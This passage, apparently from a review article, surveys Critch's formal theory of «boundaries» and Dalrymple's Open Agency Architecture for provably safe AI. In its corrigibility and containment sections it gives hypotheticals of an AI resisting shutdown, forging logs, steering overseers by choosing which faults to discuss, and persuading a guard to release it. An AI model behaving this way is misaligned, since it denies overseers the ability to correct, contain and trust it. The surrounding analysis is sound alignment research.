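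These conditions seem to admit anything that persists behind a boundary, including nonliving things that do nothing to persist. A boulder has an inside and a surface, and the rule "stay as you are" describes it well for centuries. Critch could exclude boulders by restricting which functions count as decision rules, but he left the choice of functions open.

### Crossings that violate nothing

Living systems also open their boundaries on purpose. Critch's example is two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, single-celled organisms that exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary. If Bailey's decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open its boundary too, something crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. On this account, a violation is a crossing that fails to respect the decision rule of the system inside the boundary.

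The example brings consent into the theory, but Critch gave no formula for it, and infiltration can't serve as one. Lakin's summary defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. By that definition, foreign DNA that entered Bailey without passing through its perceptions would violate its boundary, even if Bailey had opened up to receive it. Critch's own test, by contrast, would miss some violations. If a predator imitated Alex's chemical signals to get Bailey to open up, Bailey's decision rule would still be working normally, so the test would not detect a problem. A boundary protocol would have to distinguish these cases, and later proposals for safe AI faced the same difficulty.

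Critch also suggested that respect for boundaries is more than a preference that some organisms happen to have. He guessed that when living systems form colonies, even fairly arbitrary ones, standard protocols for respecting boundaries tend to emerge. Boundaries would then be a "Schelling" concept, one that different parties settle on without prior agreement because it stands out to all of them. He reasoned that strangers are more likely to agree on something they can define in terms of information and causation than on something that depends on one party's tastes. Critch described this idea as speculative and added, "I think there's a theorem here", but he did not state or prove one.

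Critch supported the idea with the Belmont Report, a set of ethical principles for research on human subjects that includes respect for people's autonomy and has some legal force in the United States. He regarded science as a kind of superhuman intelligence and the report as one of the clearest statements of how such an intelligence should treat human beings. But people wrote those principles to protect other people, so the report is weak evidence about what colonies of arbitrary organisms would do. The coin examples raise another problem, because two parties who choose different time steps, or who disagree about which histories are likely, will calculate different amounts of infiltration for the same event. They would need to agree on the time step and the likelihoods before they could use the measure to settle a dispute.

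One reader thought that Critch had the relation between boundaries and cooperation backwards. The reader compared boundaries to cars, which are useful for getting to places but which it would be a mistake to stay in for ever. Boundaries are useful for cooperation, the reader argued, but relying on them too much leads to loneliness. The reader wanted to start from a situation and a goal and ask which boundaries would help. The reader also asked what the theory could say about a baby that gradually becomes separate from its mother, or a dying person who loses agency over several years. Both cases are awkward for a definition that divides the world in the same way at every step. Animals that walk about present the same difficulty, and *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (2023) later based an objection on them.

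### Active inference and other relatives

Critch's definition is closest to Friston's active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as probabilistic inference. Friston's sensory and active states correspond to Critch's passive and active boundary, and both *Answering Schrödinger's question* and *Knowing one's place* exclude the same direct influences. After finishing his second draft, Critch was encouraged to find that *Active Inference* (2022), by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, contains a diagram nearly identical to his own and also applies the idea to communities. But he had trouble working out what Friston meant by a "decision" or an "action", and had built his own version from the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

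Critch disagreed with active inference mainly about what organisms do behind their boundaries. In active inference, an organism minimises free energy, a quantity that limits how surprising its perceptions can be according to its own model of the world. Critch gave three reasons for rejecting this. First, many organisms look for something good enough instead of minimising anything. Second, a theory of minimisation leaves out bargains in which organisms save energy together and spend it on whatever else they want. Third, he thought it more likely that organisms exist because they keep themselves working as decision-makers than because they avoid surprise.

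The second reason seems to confuse two meanings of "energy". Free energy in this theory is a measure of information, which organisms can't store and use. The third reason points to a real difference, though a narrower one than it first appears. Critch's description error can also measure surprise, but it is the surprise of an outside observer trying to predict the organism. His definition doesn't require the organism to have a model of the world, which makes it easier to apply to a cell or a country.

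Critch described his formalism as a lot like a Cartesian frame extended over time, with Garrabrant's "agent" divided further into viscera and boundary. He also compared it with functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. An agent that follows this theory chooses as though it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure. In effect, it draws its boundary around all the places where that procedure runs. This would answer the question about the two identical robots, since each would count both as "itself". But Critch pointed out that someone still has to say when two programs run the same procedure, and which parts of a program are its inputs, outputs and internals. The problem of where to draw the boundary moves from physical space to the space of possible algorithms, where it remains unsolved.

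### Garrabrant's objections

Garrabrant called the post "my favorite thing I have read on lesswrong in the last year". He agreed that boundaries are crucial for decision theory and bargaining, and that an agent should think of its decisions as interventions on its own boundary. *Boundaries vs Frames* explains the connection with decision theory. Once the world is divided into agent and environment, a fixed environment determines which world would have resulted from each of the agent's options, including those it didn't choose. Emmy lacks this information in the problem of embedded agency.

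Garrabrant learned most from the direction of the arrows in Critch's post. He had been treating the separation as symmetric, so that swapping the inside and the outside made no difference. He wrote that he already knew this was a mistake, but that the post showed him how important it was.

His first objection, which he called a philosophical nitpick, was that he would treat the boundary as the overlap between the agent and the environment, belonging to both. For example, suppose the temperature of a metal rod varies along its length, and the rod's midpoint counts as part of both halves. Not every temperature pattern on the left fits every pattern on the right, because the two must have the same temperature at the midpoint. Once that temperature is fixed, any left pattern that has it can be combined with any right pattern that has it. *Boundaries vs Frames* calls the midpoint a "thick" boundary.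 It separates the halves in a sense that depends only on which combinations are possible, not on their probabilities.

Garrabrant objected more seriously to the split between active and passive. He would have defined the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information coming from the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest that contains all the information coming from the environment. These parts could overlap. Critch replied that his wording didn't require a clean split, since each part could have a little of the other's character. To sort the features into two groups, he proposed the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a result among those who contributed to it. Each feature would go to whichever side controls more of it. Garrabrant admitted he had been responding to an old draft, but he still found the forced split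 unrealistic because he thought some features would seem to be under the control of both sides or neither.

A hand feeling its way along a wall in the dark is such a feature. Suppose the muscles and the wall each push a fingertip left or right at random, and the fingertip follows the muscles 60 per cent of the time and the wall 40 per cent. If we count the fingertip as active, the wall's influence on it is infiltration, about 0.24 bits per step. If we count it as passive, the muscles' influence on it is exfiltration, about 0.40 bits per step. Critch's method would count it as active, which gives the smaller leak. But there is a leak either way, entirely because the fingertip has to be counted as one or the other.

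Garrabrant also disliked building the theory out of physical nodes, and *Boundaries vs Frames* explains why. One can divide a world by sorting its objects into those inside and those outside, or by picking out independent features of its state. With two light switches, for example, the facts "the first switch is on" and "the switches match" together determine the state of both, but the second fact isn't located in either switch. Every division of objects gives a division of features, but not vice versa. Garrabrant thought the distinction would become important because genes, memes and algorithms have no obvious place in space, and he predicted that such informational organisms would become increasingly powerful relative to physical ones.

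Critch's definition already allowed $V$, $A$, $P$ and $E$ to be features without locations, so he and Garrabrant disagreed less than the objection suggests. Critch replied that he wanted the word "boundary" to cover social boundaries, which are hard to express in terms of particles. He suggested using "partition" for a division of objects, "factorization" for a division of features, and "boundary" for either, and Garrabrant agreed completely.

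### The problem of time

Garrabrant's objection to linear time was harder to answer. He often complained about models in which a thing persists along a single line of time, and he thought this was an especially serious problem here. He saw both time and boundaries as mostly about "screening off", which happens when knowing one set of facts makes a second set irrelevant to a third. A theory of boundaries that takes time for granted may therefore assume part of what it should explain.

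He had been working on an alternative called finite factored sets. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast episode about this work, introduces the problem with a game of chess. A player's guess about the opponent's next move influences the player's current move, which then influences what the opponent does. Because the guess is about a move that hasn't happened yet, simply ordering events by clock time is an awkward way to model these dependencies.

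Finite factored sets describe a world by a list of independent factors, such as two coins. The history of a fact is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of how the first coin landed contains only the first coin, while the history of whether the coins match contains both. One fact comes before another if its history is part of the other's history, so how the first coin landed comes before whether the coins match. Two facts are "orthogonal", Garrabrant's counterpart to independence, if their histories share no factors. The theory defines both time and separation by comparing histories, without needing a clock.

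Garrabrant offered no replacement definition of a boundary, but he suggested that an agent's boundary might include the history of its development. The person who remembers the mountain shows what this could mean, since having seen the mountain earlier explains why the memory matches the landscape. He conceded that this wasn't very workable as advice, and that saying something interesting with a simple notion of time was better than saying nothing. Finite factored sets also couldn't express the direction of information flow, the feature of Critch's post that he had praised most.

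Dalrymple returned to the question in February 2024, in a written dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* He credited the mathematics of boundaries to Critch but called its global clock "clearly inadequate". He preferred a partial order of causal precedence, in which some events come before others and the remaining pairs are unordered. For example, if two people post letters from different cities on the same morning, neither can have influenced the other's letter, so the order in which they posted them can be left undefined. Dalrymple thought a partial order might be enough for his purposes. He considered Garrabrant's approach better still and said he wouldn't be shocked if it turned out to be necessary, but he expected it to make boundaries even harder to define.

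## December 2022 to March 2023: alignment problems restated as boundary problems

In *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, after defining boundaries, Critch (2022) returned to eight problems that alignment researchers had already named. He had planned to survey them quickly and examine one in depth, and he asked LessWrong readers to vote on which.

| Problem | What it is | Interest score (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|
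| Preference plasticity | People's preferences change over time, so it is unclear what an AI aligned with them should aim for | 12 |
| Mesa-optimizers | Training can produce a model that is itself an optimizer and pursues something other than the training goal | 9 |
| Containment, or "boxing" | Confining an AI so that it affects the world only through chosen output channels | 7 |
| Unscoped consequentialism | An AI that judges actions only by their results will, for many goals, have reason to resist correction and containment | 7 |
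| Mild optimization | Getting an AI to optimize no more than it has to | 7 |
| Counterfactuals | Defining what would have happened if an AI had chosen differently | 6 |
| Impact regularization | Defining "change to the environment" so that designers can penalize side effects | 5 |
| Corrigibility | Building an AI that cooperates when its creators try to correct it | 3 |

In the end Critch covered all eight problems briefly, roughly in order of votes, and wrote that each probably deserved its own post. He moved corrigibility from last place to the front because he saw it as the counterpart of preference plasticity, which had won the vote. Corrigibility concerns people changing AI systems, while preference plasticity largely concerns AI systems changing people.

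### Changing people and correcting machines

Rules such as Bayes' theorem specify how much new evidence should change a belief, but there is no such rule for preferences. Asking people which rule they would prefer raises the same question about that preference. Critch described letting someone change your preferences as opening a boundary, so the question becomes when to open it. He thought people do this constantly and with little control. Beliefs and moral judgements "slosh around" between them, which helps hold society together because people who want the same things get along more easily. Embryonic cells are also open to each other's influence, yet they build a body, and Levin's work on gap junctions suggested to Critch that the pattern of openings and closings explains how. He hoped an abstract account of that pattern would show when people should let their preferences change.

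This is a research proposal and gives no condition to test. A biologist can check whether an embryo has succeeded by looking for a working animal, but there is no agreed way to check whether a group of people has succeeded. Converged preferences are not enough, because a cult's members have those too.

Critch split corrigibility into two requirements. The AI must let people reach into its processing to shut it down, stop an action before it happens or rewrite its code. It must also not interfere too much with a person's thinking about whether to correct it. Without this second requirement, which Garrabrant suggested including, an AI could leave its off switch working but persuade everyone not to use it. The requirement protects a boundary around the person. An AI would violate it by tampering with someone's perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that left them less able to decide for themselves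 whether to correct the AI.

Critch describes an incorrigible AI, one that resists correction or shutdown, as having a boundary that is too well defended. A solution to corrigibility would prescribe how and when the AI should open it. The goal can't be low infiltration, because the AI has to let in its operators and keep out thieves, and infiltration is measured in bits regardless of who sent them. The rules for opening the boundary would form a boundary protocol, a concept Critch had left undefined in October. His October definition of boundaries also creates a problem, because an AI that fit it well would maintain itself and so tend to refuse a shutdown.

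The second requirement is harder to test. Suppose an engineer decides every day whether to stop an AI, and the AI shows her forged logs. Like a spoken lie, this would not be infiltration. Critch's wording here does cover the forged logs, because he included perceptions, but an honest warning on the screen also changes her perceptions. Whether either one breaks the requirement depends on how much interference is "too much" and what diminishes her autonomy, and Critch gave no measure of either.

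True statements can interfere too. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, suggested in the comments that people tend to think about whatever their neighbours think about, more than they copy their neighbours' beliefs. Critch agreed that this might be the main route. He added that a group that keeps discussing the evidence for a claim, when there is also evidence against it, will probably come to believe the claim too strongly. An AI could steer its overseers in this way by choosing which of its faults to talk about.

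Critch didn't propose a test, but a rough one is possible. Suppose the AI is faulty on half of all days. Using independent logs, the engineer stops it on 90 per cent of the faulty days and 10 per cent of the good ones, so her decision contains about 0.53 bits of information about whether there is a fault. If soothing commentary from the AI leads her to stop it on only half of the faulty days, the figure drops to about 0.15 bits. If helpful commentary instead makes her right on 99 per cent of both faulty and good days, it rises to about 0.92 bits. Both commentaries influence her, but only the soothing one makes her decisions worse. This measure isn't enough by itself, because her decision would contain a full bit of information if the AI seized her hand and pressed the button on exactly the faulty days. A usable condition would need her decisions to track the faults and infiltration to stay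 low.

Lakin wondered in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* whether boundaries might be a clearer way to think about whatever "corrigibility" refers to. Dalrymple wanted to replace corrigibility as a target, and called defending people's boundaries "nowhere near as anti-natural or buck-passing".

### Mesa-optimizers, boxes and electricians

To restate the problem of mesa-optimizers, Critch pictured three loops. In the innermost, a trained model runs; in the middle one, training shapes the model; in the outermost, people try out different specifications of what they want. Inner alignment fails when the running model violates the intentions implicit in its training, and outer alignment fails when training violates the intentions of the people who set it up. Critch described both failures as breaking someone's abstraction, by which he meant a simplified picture of the world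 that still works for making predictions. If $w$ is the full state of the world, $\mathrm{Abstr}(w)$ the simplified picture, and $T$ and $T'$ the rules by which the world and the picture move forward in time, then a good abstraction satisfies

$$T'(\mathrm{Abstr}(w))\approx \mathrm{Abstr}(T(w))$$

A simplified picture of the world works when running it forward gives about the same result as letting the world run and then simplifying it. A shop manager, for instance, may think only in terms of satisfaction scores and returning customers, and expect the two to rise together. If an AI raises the scores by surveying only people who are already happy, the prediction fails because the outcome now depends on who gets surveyed, a detail the manager left out. Critch counted this leak of omitted details into the picture as a kind of boundary violation.

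Here one can measure how badly the simplified picture predicts, but that error is not a measure of harm. The telephone must have made many people's predictions worse without harming them, and an AI could harm everyone while making their predictions excellent, by making the world very dull. Critch concluded that optimizers tend to violate boundaries unless they specifically respect them. He offered this as an observation and did not test it on any trained model.

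Containment is the easiest problem to restate as a boundary problem, since a box is already a boundary. Critch advised defining containment by information flow instead of preferences. Others had proposed that a properly aligned AI would need no box, or would stay in one because people preferred it to. Under Critch's definition, an AI is contained if information leaves the box only through permitted channels, which can be tested. The definition doesn't limit what the AI may say through those channels, so an AI that persuaded its guard to release it would still count as contained until it was released.

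Critch's proposal for consequentialism was a new kind of agent, the "scoped consequentialist", which has a goal and a scope, and reasons within the scope to choose actions within the scope that achieve the goal. An electrician, for example, may affect your life through the repairs you have agreed to, but he may not sneak in to unplug your heater, even if that would prevent electrical faults. He also oversteps if he rigs your thermostat to email your mother from your account, even if the email asks her to bring wire cutters for the job. Nobody minds if he overhears you talking about a television series and makes a joke.

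The scope limits the agent's methods as well as its results, sometimes including what it is supposed to think about. Critch thought it was a mistake to combine goal and scope into one function to maximize. One reason to agree is that a large enough gain can always outweigh a penalty for overstepping. Engineers could test part of this by listing what a system may read and change, much as Miller's object-capability systems do. They couldn't tell from the list why the joke is fine and the email isn't, and Critch relied on the reader's judgement for that.

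He treated mild optimization and impact regularization together, as knowing when work is "enough" and when it is "too much". Enough usually means enough to sustain a living or life-supporting system, such as enough food for a person or enough money for a business. Too much often means violating such a system's boundary, for instance by invading someone's privacy or destroying a park to build a road. A designer looking for side effects therefore no longer has to consider every change in the world. The approach gives little help with a task like proving a theorem, where no living system determines how much is enough.

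The boundary approach can also miss a catastrophe. A reader of the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone would die without any boundary being crossed. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be theft, but this answers the objection only in cases where the AI made such a promise.

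The last restatement concerns counterfactuals. To ask what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, one has to change some part of the world and leave the rest to work as usual. Critch pointed out that his definition already identifies this part as the active boundary. The agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong by trying to deduce its own action. On Critch's approach, it would set the action directly and work out what follows.

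The same difficulty arises in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where two identical agents are certain to act alike. With the two firms' payoffs from earlier, a twin who takes the other's choice as fixed will cheat, and both get 1. If she counts both bodies as one organism for this decision, she cooperates and both get 3. Critch recommended counting them as one, since no Markov blanket separates her from her twin. This still leaves the problem of where to draw the boundary. He expected the method to simplify many decision problems, but probably not all.

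### Are boundaries more fundamental than preferences?

Throughout the post, Critch avoided writing that people *prefer* a boundary to be respected, because he wanted to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. He thought boundaries were probably a better basis for a good working relationship between humanity and AI. His main reason was that different observers can often detect the same boundary just by counting bits of mutual information, whereas they can only infer preferences from behaviour.

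One reader objected that preferences exist in the world and can be in plain view, as when someone reads a program's source code, but granted that this is unusual, especially for humans. Preferences that aren't visible are probably inside a boundary, which supports Critch's claim that boundaries are easier to detect. It doesn't show that boundaries matter independently of what anyone wants. A surgeon and a knife attacker both cut through skin, and the difference is whether the person agreed to it. Observers also won't always agree on the count of bits, as the coin examples showed.

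Critch gave a better argument three months later, in the comments on his essay *Acausal normalcy* (2023). Wei Dai, who has written extensively on decision theory, asked why distant civilizations would settle on norms instead of merging their utility functions into one. Critch replied that merging itself opens a boundary, which is risky. The parties must decide whether to merge, how far, and by what formula, and one of them may have exaggerated its preferences to exploit the procedure.

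The formula for combining utilities affects who gets what. Suppose A and B divide 10 units, each values a unit at 1, and they agree to maximize the sum of their utilities. Any split gives the same total. If B rewrites itself to value each unit at 10, the sum is highest when B gets everything. If they instead maximize the product of their utilities, as in Nash's solution, they get 5 each whether or not B changes. Critch cited Garrabrant's observation that adding utilities is more like having no boundary and multiplying them is more like having one. The product also needs a zero from which to count each party's gains, which is the fallback Critch had wanted boundaries to supply in July. Still, the parties would choose between the formulas by consulting their preferences, so the argument shows that utilities aren't enough, but not that boundaries come first.

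Another commenter found it simpler to think about fulfilling preferences. The commenter argued that people want strangers to stay out of their homes far more than they want strangers to dress well, and that this difference might fully explain the special status of boundaries. Critch doesn't appear to have answered this.

### Would other civilizations respect boundaries?

*Acausal normalcy* is about agreements between civilizations that can never communicate. Critch thought that reasoning about another civilization takes much less computation than simulating it, and that it is better to ask what civilizations in general would value than to look for one trading partner. He also thought civilizations can agree on norms as well as trades, and can refuse certain trades altogether. These were objections to the usual account, in which two civilizations simulate each other and trade. For example,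 one makes paperclips because the other values them, and the other raises happy animals in return.

Agreement by reasoning alone looks circular, since each party's support for a norm depends on everyone else's. Critch answered with Payor's Lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. Write $\Box x$ for "$x$ is provable". If one can prove

$$\Box(\Box x\to x)\to x$$

then one can prove $x$. The proof takes six lines. If $x$ is provable, then so is the weaker statement $\Box x\to x$, and the premise gives $x$. That establishes $\Box x\to x$. Having proved this, we know it is provable, and the premise now gives $x$ outright. Let $x$ be "everyone supports this norm". If proving that provable support would be real support is enough to make everyone support the norm, then everyone does, and the circle closes.

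The lemma works for any norm, so the case for boundaries needs a separate argument. Critch now defined respecting a boundary as making one's approach depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. He compared "get my consent before entering my home" with "copy each season's fashions". Most people find the second norm shallower, and he claimed this is because only the first concerns a boundary. He held that moral beings need boundaries to exist, and he still thought strangers could easily agree on norms about them. His example on a cosmic scale was that aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. He put off arguing strongly for the claim, and one commenter wanted the passage removed because neither the essay nor the earlier sequence had justified the claim.

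A later reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* found the idea somewhat plausible but far from clear, and wrote that Critch had produced few compelling mathematical models of it. The reviewer noted that, for all anyone knows, most civilizations hate logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them. The reviewer also doubted that proofs are the right model, since searching for them is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond toy games.

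Some critics doubted that norms of respecting boundaries would restrain a powerful AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Acausal normalcy* argued that the stronger a being is, the less it gains from cooperating, though it may be unsure how strong it is compared with others. The reader added that humans might not count as partners, or that our treatment of animals might already have marked us as defectors. Another sceptic thought that boundaries between people hold because anyone who breaks through them gets hurt, which would hardly restrain a much more capable AI. Critch had already conceded much of this. He strongly suspected that AI systems would not discover and obey such norms automatically, and told readers not to expect a solution to AI safety.

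Critch argued the case at length three years later in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), which asked how a vast range of civilizations would answer "is stealing good or bad?" if all of them were trying to give the same answer. He defined stealing as violating the resource boundaries of an agent capable of coordination, without permission and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. There is a short argument that stealing is bad, because any group needs some stable expectations to function, and no comparably short argument that it is good. Everyone would notice this difference and expect others to notice it, so they would converge on "bad". Critch told a commenter that the example came from the boundaries work. He had looked for an English word for not taking things out of someone else's boundary and found "not stealing".

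Wei Dai was unconvinced, noting that he regularly terminates AI coding agents that have gone wrong and takes back their resources. He argued that a civilization of countless agents aligned to one superintelligence might do the same all day, and either approve of stealing or never consider it a moral question. Critch replied that if someone constantly interrupts an agent, it makes more sense to draw the boundary around the larger system. He also stressed that his claim was about what civilizations would answer under the imagined conditions, and that everyone could converge on a norm that hardly anyone follows.

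## From December 2022: boundaries in proposals for provably safe AI

In December 2022, Dalrymple, posting as davidad, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a plan for building an AI system that would help end the period of acute risk from AI without creating catastrophic risks of its own. He proposed using very capable AI only for bounded tasks, and acting on its plans only after proving that they meet certain safety conditions. The proof requires these conditions to be stated mathematically, and boundaries were his best candidate for their content.

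### The Open Agency Architecture

The plan separates tasks that a single trained system might otherwise do together: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting. Dalrymple's precedent was MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of a game and uses that model to plan.

In the Open Agency Architecture, AI services would help scientists write a formal model of the relevant parts of the world. Other AI services would help people express, in that model's terms, what they want and what they want to rule out. A learning algorithm would then search for policies (rules for what to do in each situation) that do well inside the model, and a program called a model checker would try to prove limits on how badly each policy could go. Finally, a bargaining formula would pick a policy that balances the stakeholders' interests, and the stakeholders would decide whether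 to deploy it. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, compares the world-model to Google Earth combined with two video games, one about a city and the other about spaceflight.

Capable AI does much of this work, but the proofs don't depend on trusting it. The model checker may use an AI's guesses about where to look for a proof. A bad guess slows the search but doesn't cause the checker to accept a false proof.

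Scientists disagree about how the world works, so the model can't be a single set of probabilities. Dalrymple wanted to use many sets and judge each policy by the worst of them, an approach called infra-Bayesianism. Suppose the stakeholders will accept a one-in-a-million chance of poisoning a river. Under a given policy, the chance is one in ten million according to one theory of how a chemical spreads, and one in ten thousand according to another. The policy fails even if most chemists favour the first theory, and nobody has to estimate how likely the second is to be true. Any mixture of the two theories gives a chance between those two figures, so checking the two is enough.

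The policies would also have time limits. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow agents that carry out its tasks, though Dalrymple's post allowed the top-level policy decades. An agent's reward would turn negative if it failed to stop in time. Using a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button was meant to avoid the problem of corrigibility, since the system would not have to accept an order to stop.

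The plan depends on four assumptions: that people can build a good enough world-model that they also understand, that a manageable set of prohibitions is enough for safety, that model checking can work on very capable systems, and that time limits can prevent an AI from locking in its own decisions. Dalrymple thought that any mistake in these assumptions would show up before deployment. Kolly and Segerie were less confident. They noted that the largest neural networks researchers could verify had grown from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022, but that researchers could still verify agents only in simple environments. They also expected the plan to require the major laboratories to stop building larger models for at least a year.

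### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

The assumption about prohibitions is the one that involves boundaries. Dalrymple called it the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, "deontic" meaning concerned with duties and prohibitions. Let $\tau$ be a finite history of the world, as described in the model. The hypothesis concerns a set of features $f_1,\dots,f_n$ that people can understand, each of which gives every history a score no higher than zero:

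$$f_i(\tau)\in(-\infty,0]$$

A score of zero means that nothing the feature prohibits has happened. The hypothesis is that there is a set of features with two properties: if all the scores are near zero, we can be reasonably confident that an existential catastrophe is very unlikely, and it is very probably possible to keep all the scores at zero with technology that science can reach.

A rule can easily be enough for safety without being achievable, or the reverse. "Nobody ever dies" would be enough for safety, but no technology could achieve it. "Nobody launches a nuclear missile on a Tuesday" is achievable but would still allow launches on other days. The hypothesis is that there can be a set of prohibitions that is both achievable and enough for safety, and that people can read and check.

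Each feature's score also has an upper limit of zero and has to be close to it, so no amount of clean water can compensate for a poisoned village. This is one way to separate an agent's goal from its scope, as Critch recommended in the same month.

Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. They add that he was thinking of conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks until someone found a better solution, and that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky.

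Dalrymple looked for the right condition, $Q$, between two others:

$$\text{everything humanity would endorse}\;\Rightarrow\;Q\;\Rightarrow\;\text{don't kill everyone}$$

The condition on the left stands for humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Nobody can write that down. The condition on the right is short, but an AI could satisfy it by keeping one survivor in a cell. Dalrymple thought there was probably a "natural abstraction" somewhere in the large gap between them, a concept that very different learners would all arrive at because of how the world is organised. He was optimistic largely because Critch and Garrabrant had made progress in formalising boundaries.

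The safety conditions have to refer to people, but a world-model that machines helped to write may have no variable called "person", and the next version may divide up the world differently. In a December 2022 remark that Lakin included in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Dalrymple said he wanted a core safety property that would imply at least that nobody is killed, "relative to alien and shifting predictive ontologies", where an ontology is the list of kinds of things that a model contains. A natural abstraction would solve this problem. If people can be identified by the pattern of influence around them, nobody has to label them in every new model.

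One would search the model for places where Critch's four-part division approximately holds, identify which of these are people, and give each person a feature that drops below zero when something gets in by a forbidden route. Dalrymple's post gives no formula for such a feature, but the negative of Critch's infiltration measure would have the right form, since it is never positive and equals zero when nothing leaks in.

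Keeping such a feature at zero would be impossible if every cough on a bus counted. Dalrymple dealt with part of this problem in a footnote. For an initial period, while the AI is building infrastructure on a planetary scale, only the difference its own actions make to the features would count, so a cough that would have happened anyway would not. After that period, the features as he defined them would cover violations by anyone. The AI could then no longer meet the requirement by doing nothing, because its task would have changed from leaving people alone to protecting them from each other.

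### Violence, pandemics and cancer

Protecting boundaries would leave out much of what people want from medicine. Kolly and Segerie quote Dalrymple as saying that the plan would keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer. A bullet or a virus comes from outside a person's Markov blanket, whereas a tumour grows inside it, so an AI removing the tumour would have to cross the boundary it was supposed to preserve. Cancer kills far more people than violence does, but it doesn't threaten humanity's survival. Dalrymple accepted this limitation because the hypothesis requires only existential safety, which he thought needs very little ethics.

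The distinction depends on how the harm arrives, which the type of disease doesn't always determine. Asbestos fibres cause cancer but come from outside the body, so keeping them out of people's lungs would protect a boundary. A vaccine is one of the best defences against a pandemic, but injecting it means crossing the boundary of the skin. An AI that could only filter the air and isolate outbreaks would have to leave vaccination to people, or have a rule about who has agreed to it.

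In August 2023, Dalrymple published a list of core AI safety problems with his proposed solutions, which put more weight on buying time. Lakin quotes part of it in *Safety First*, a short post on the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. Dalrymple wanted to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a handful of bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, rather than specify what is valuable. People would then have more time, and less to lose from mistakes, while they worked on the harder problem of getting AI to do what humanity really wants.

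Another entry on the list concerns a "values handshake", in which superintelligent systems combine their goals and pursue the result together. Dalrymple thought that humans could not take part as full parties, a more pessimistic version of Critch's worry about merging utility functions. In the passage that the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces, Dalrymple proposes avoiding the handshake. People would keep superintelligent capabilities in a box and take out only plans for bounded tasks over a limited time. They would first verify that the plans meet safety criteria, including not violating "the natural boundaries of humans". He pointed out that this could work even if no AI valued people as ends in themselves.

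This means the criteria must prevent every error that goodwill might otherwise prevent. A friendly assistant that misreads an instruction may notice that the result is absurd and ask about it. Unless someone adds a similar check, the box can output anything the criteria fail to exclude.

### The February 2024 dialogue

By early 2024, Lakin was organising workshops on boundaries and wanted to know what Dalrymple hoped to get from the concept. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple answered that his ultimate goal was to formalise prohibitions on "doing harm, disrespecting autonomy, or (at the most ambitious) excluding humans from cooperation". He took these three categories from the moral philosopher Garrett Cullity, who treats concern, respect and cooperation as separate parts of morality.

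The connection with boundaries is easiest to see for harm and autonomy, since stabbing someone and controlling their movements both involve crossing their boundary. Lakin didn't see how boundaries would help with cooperation and asked for an example. Dalrymple suggested using boundaries to identify the humans in a world-model, then defining a cooperative game with those humans as players. This approach would apply even if the AI understood people's insides so well that it would otherwise treat them like computer-controlled characters in a video game. He said he hadn't thought much about this direction.

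Lakin had similarly argued that other people are sovereign from your perspective only while you lack information about their internal state. If you had a detailed scan of someone's brain and could simulate it, the idea of a boundary would no longer make sense. The problem appears in Critch's measures, where exfiltration is zero once the environment contains a perfect, up-to-date copy of the viscera, because the viscera then adds nothing to what an observer of the environment already knows. By this measure, a person about whom the AI knows everything has perfect privacy, so Dalrymple's cooperative game would have to protect that person by some other means.

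He also considered building boundaries into the AI's basic language for describing the world. This might help with modelling in general. For instance, a model could treat a flowing liquid as many small cells with a net flow across their edges. It might also make the AI's models more likely to include the beings that matter morally. But his main plan was for people to help write the models, in which case boundaries could be a layer of interpretation added afterwards. He described working through both options as the frontier of conceptual research on boundaries.

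The concept still lacked boundary protocols, which would let people consent to having their boundaries crossed. When Lakin asked for a simple example, Dalrymple described a person who agrees to have a surgeon cut them open and remove a tumour. Without such a protocol, the patient could not stop "an overzealous boundary-protector" from blocking the surgeon's blade. A system that only protects boundaries would therefore fail to cure cancer and would also prevent doctors from curing it.

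The obvious protocol is to permit a crossing when the person inside the boundary consents, but the AI then has to recognise consent, which takes more than detecting the word "yes". Doctors usually treat patients who arrive unconscious after a car crash, even though those patients can't say yes. Another patient may say yes after being lied to about the operation, or because the AI spent a month persuading them. The test Critch suggested with his paramecia can't detect such deception either.

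More than a year after proposing the Open Agency Architecture, Dalrymple was still looking for a formal version of boundaries that made him optimistic about the idea. He thought that Critch's full vision of boundary protocols, if it worked out, would be strictly better than boundaries alone, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics and hoped that Critch and others at the workshops would at least sketch it. He was also unsatisfied with the single global clock in Critch's definition.

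### Objections to boundaries as a morality

In the dialogue, Dalrymple agreed with Lakin that protecting boundaries wouldn't be enough for safety. It would also need other specifications, such as clean water and clean air, which aren't obviously inside any of the boundaries they had in mind. The dispute is about how many additional specifications it would need.

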